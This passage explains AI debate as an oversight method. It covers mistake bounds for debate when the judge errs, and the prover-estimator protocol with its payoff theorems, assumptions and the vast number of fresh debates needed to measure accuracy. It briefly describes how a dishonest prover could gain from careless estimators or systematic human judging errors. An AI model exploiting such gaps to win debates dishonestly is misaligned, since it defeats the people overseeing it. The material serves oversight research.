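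Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds. The judge is then right in three quarters of the remaining two thirds, which is half of all rounds. The verdicts are no more informative than coin flips, so the debaters can only guess. Over 300 rounds, 100 faulty rounds cause 150 mistakes on average.

Lechner and colleagues also prove that cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. This limit is vacuous once it exceeds the number of rounds, which for d = 10 happens when the judge errs in more than about 0.6 percent of them. A guarantee for continued training would therefore require a very reliable judge, even with cooperative debaters. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent would learn as efficiently as the procedure in the proof.

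### Estimating correctness from the payoff

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* instead uses the debater's average payoff to show whether training has succeeded. A prover answers a question and splits its argument into subclaims. An estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on it until a person judges a final statement. At each level, the prover gains if it correctly predicts whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and loses if it gets the direction wrong.

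The new game avoids a weakness of earlier rules. Suppose a prover falsely claims that a huge number is prime. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor. Under the earlier rules, the opponent has to pick a range that contains a factor and will probably fail. In the new game, the estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. The prover can't tell which of these estimates is far off, so it gains little.

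Two theorems connect the prover's payoff to its accuracy. Let s be the number of levels and ρ the stability of the argument, meaning that if each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most x, the conclusion's is at most ρx. An honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(s+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that holds its average payoff v to at most its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(s+1), plus a small error η. Against such an estimator,

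share of correct answers ≥ (v − η) ρ^(s+1)

For ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. If η is negligible, a payoff of 0.00024 shows that almost all the answers are right, but half that payoff guarantees only that half of them are.

An honest prover with an unstable argument may earn less than this, so a low payoff doesn't prove dishonesty. A high payoff shows honesty only if the estimator plays well enough, because careless probabilities let a dishonest prover earn more. A poor opponent makes verdicts unreliable in other forms of debate too. The paper therefore assumes that training reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the estimator responds almost as well as it can to this particular prover.

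Finding such an estimator may be impractical because the limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^89 for the 99 published papers in the earlier example. The theorem treats q as a small constant. It also assumes that the person judging the final statement is always right, so systematic human errors could raise a dishonest prover's payoff.

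The payoff in these theorems is an average over the distribution of questions, which the developer can only estimate. The average over training questions is not a reliable estimate, because training has raised the payoff on those questions in particular. The developer therefore has to run new debates on fresh questions after training. Nobody needs to know their answers, which is the method's main advantage over an ordinary test, but a person must judge the final statement of each debate.

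This can take a very large number of debates because the payoffs are so small. With ρ = 4 and five levels, measuring the share of correct answers to within 1 percentage point means measuring the average payoff to within about 0.0000024. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, guaranteeing that precision with Hoeffding's inequality takes about a trillion debates at 95 percent confidence, and even a precision of 10 percentage points takes 10 billion. Fewer would be enough if the payoffs varied little between debates, but the developer would have to verify that low variation on fresh questions too.
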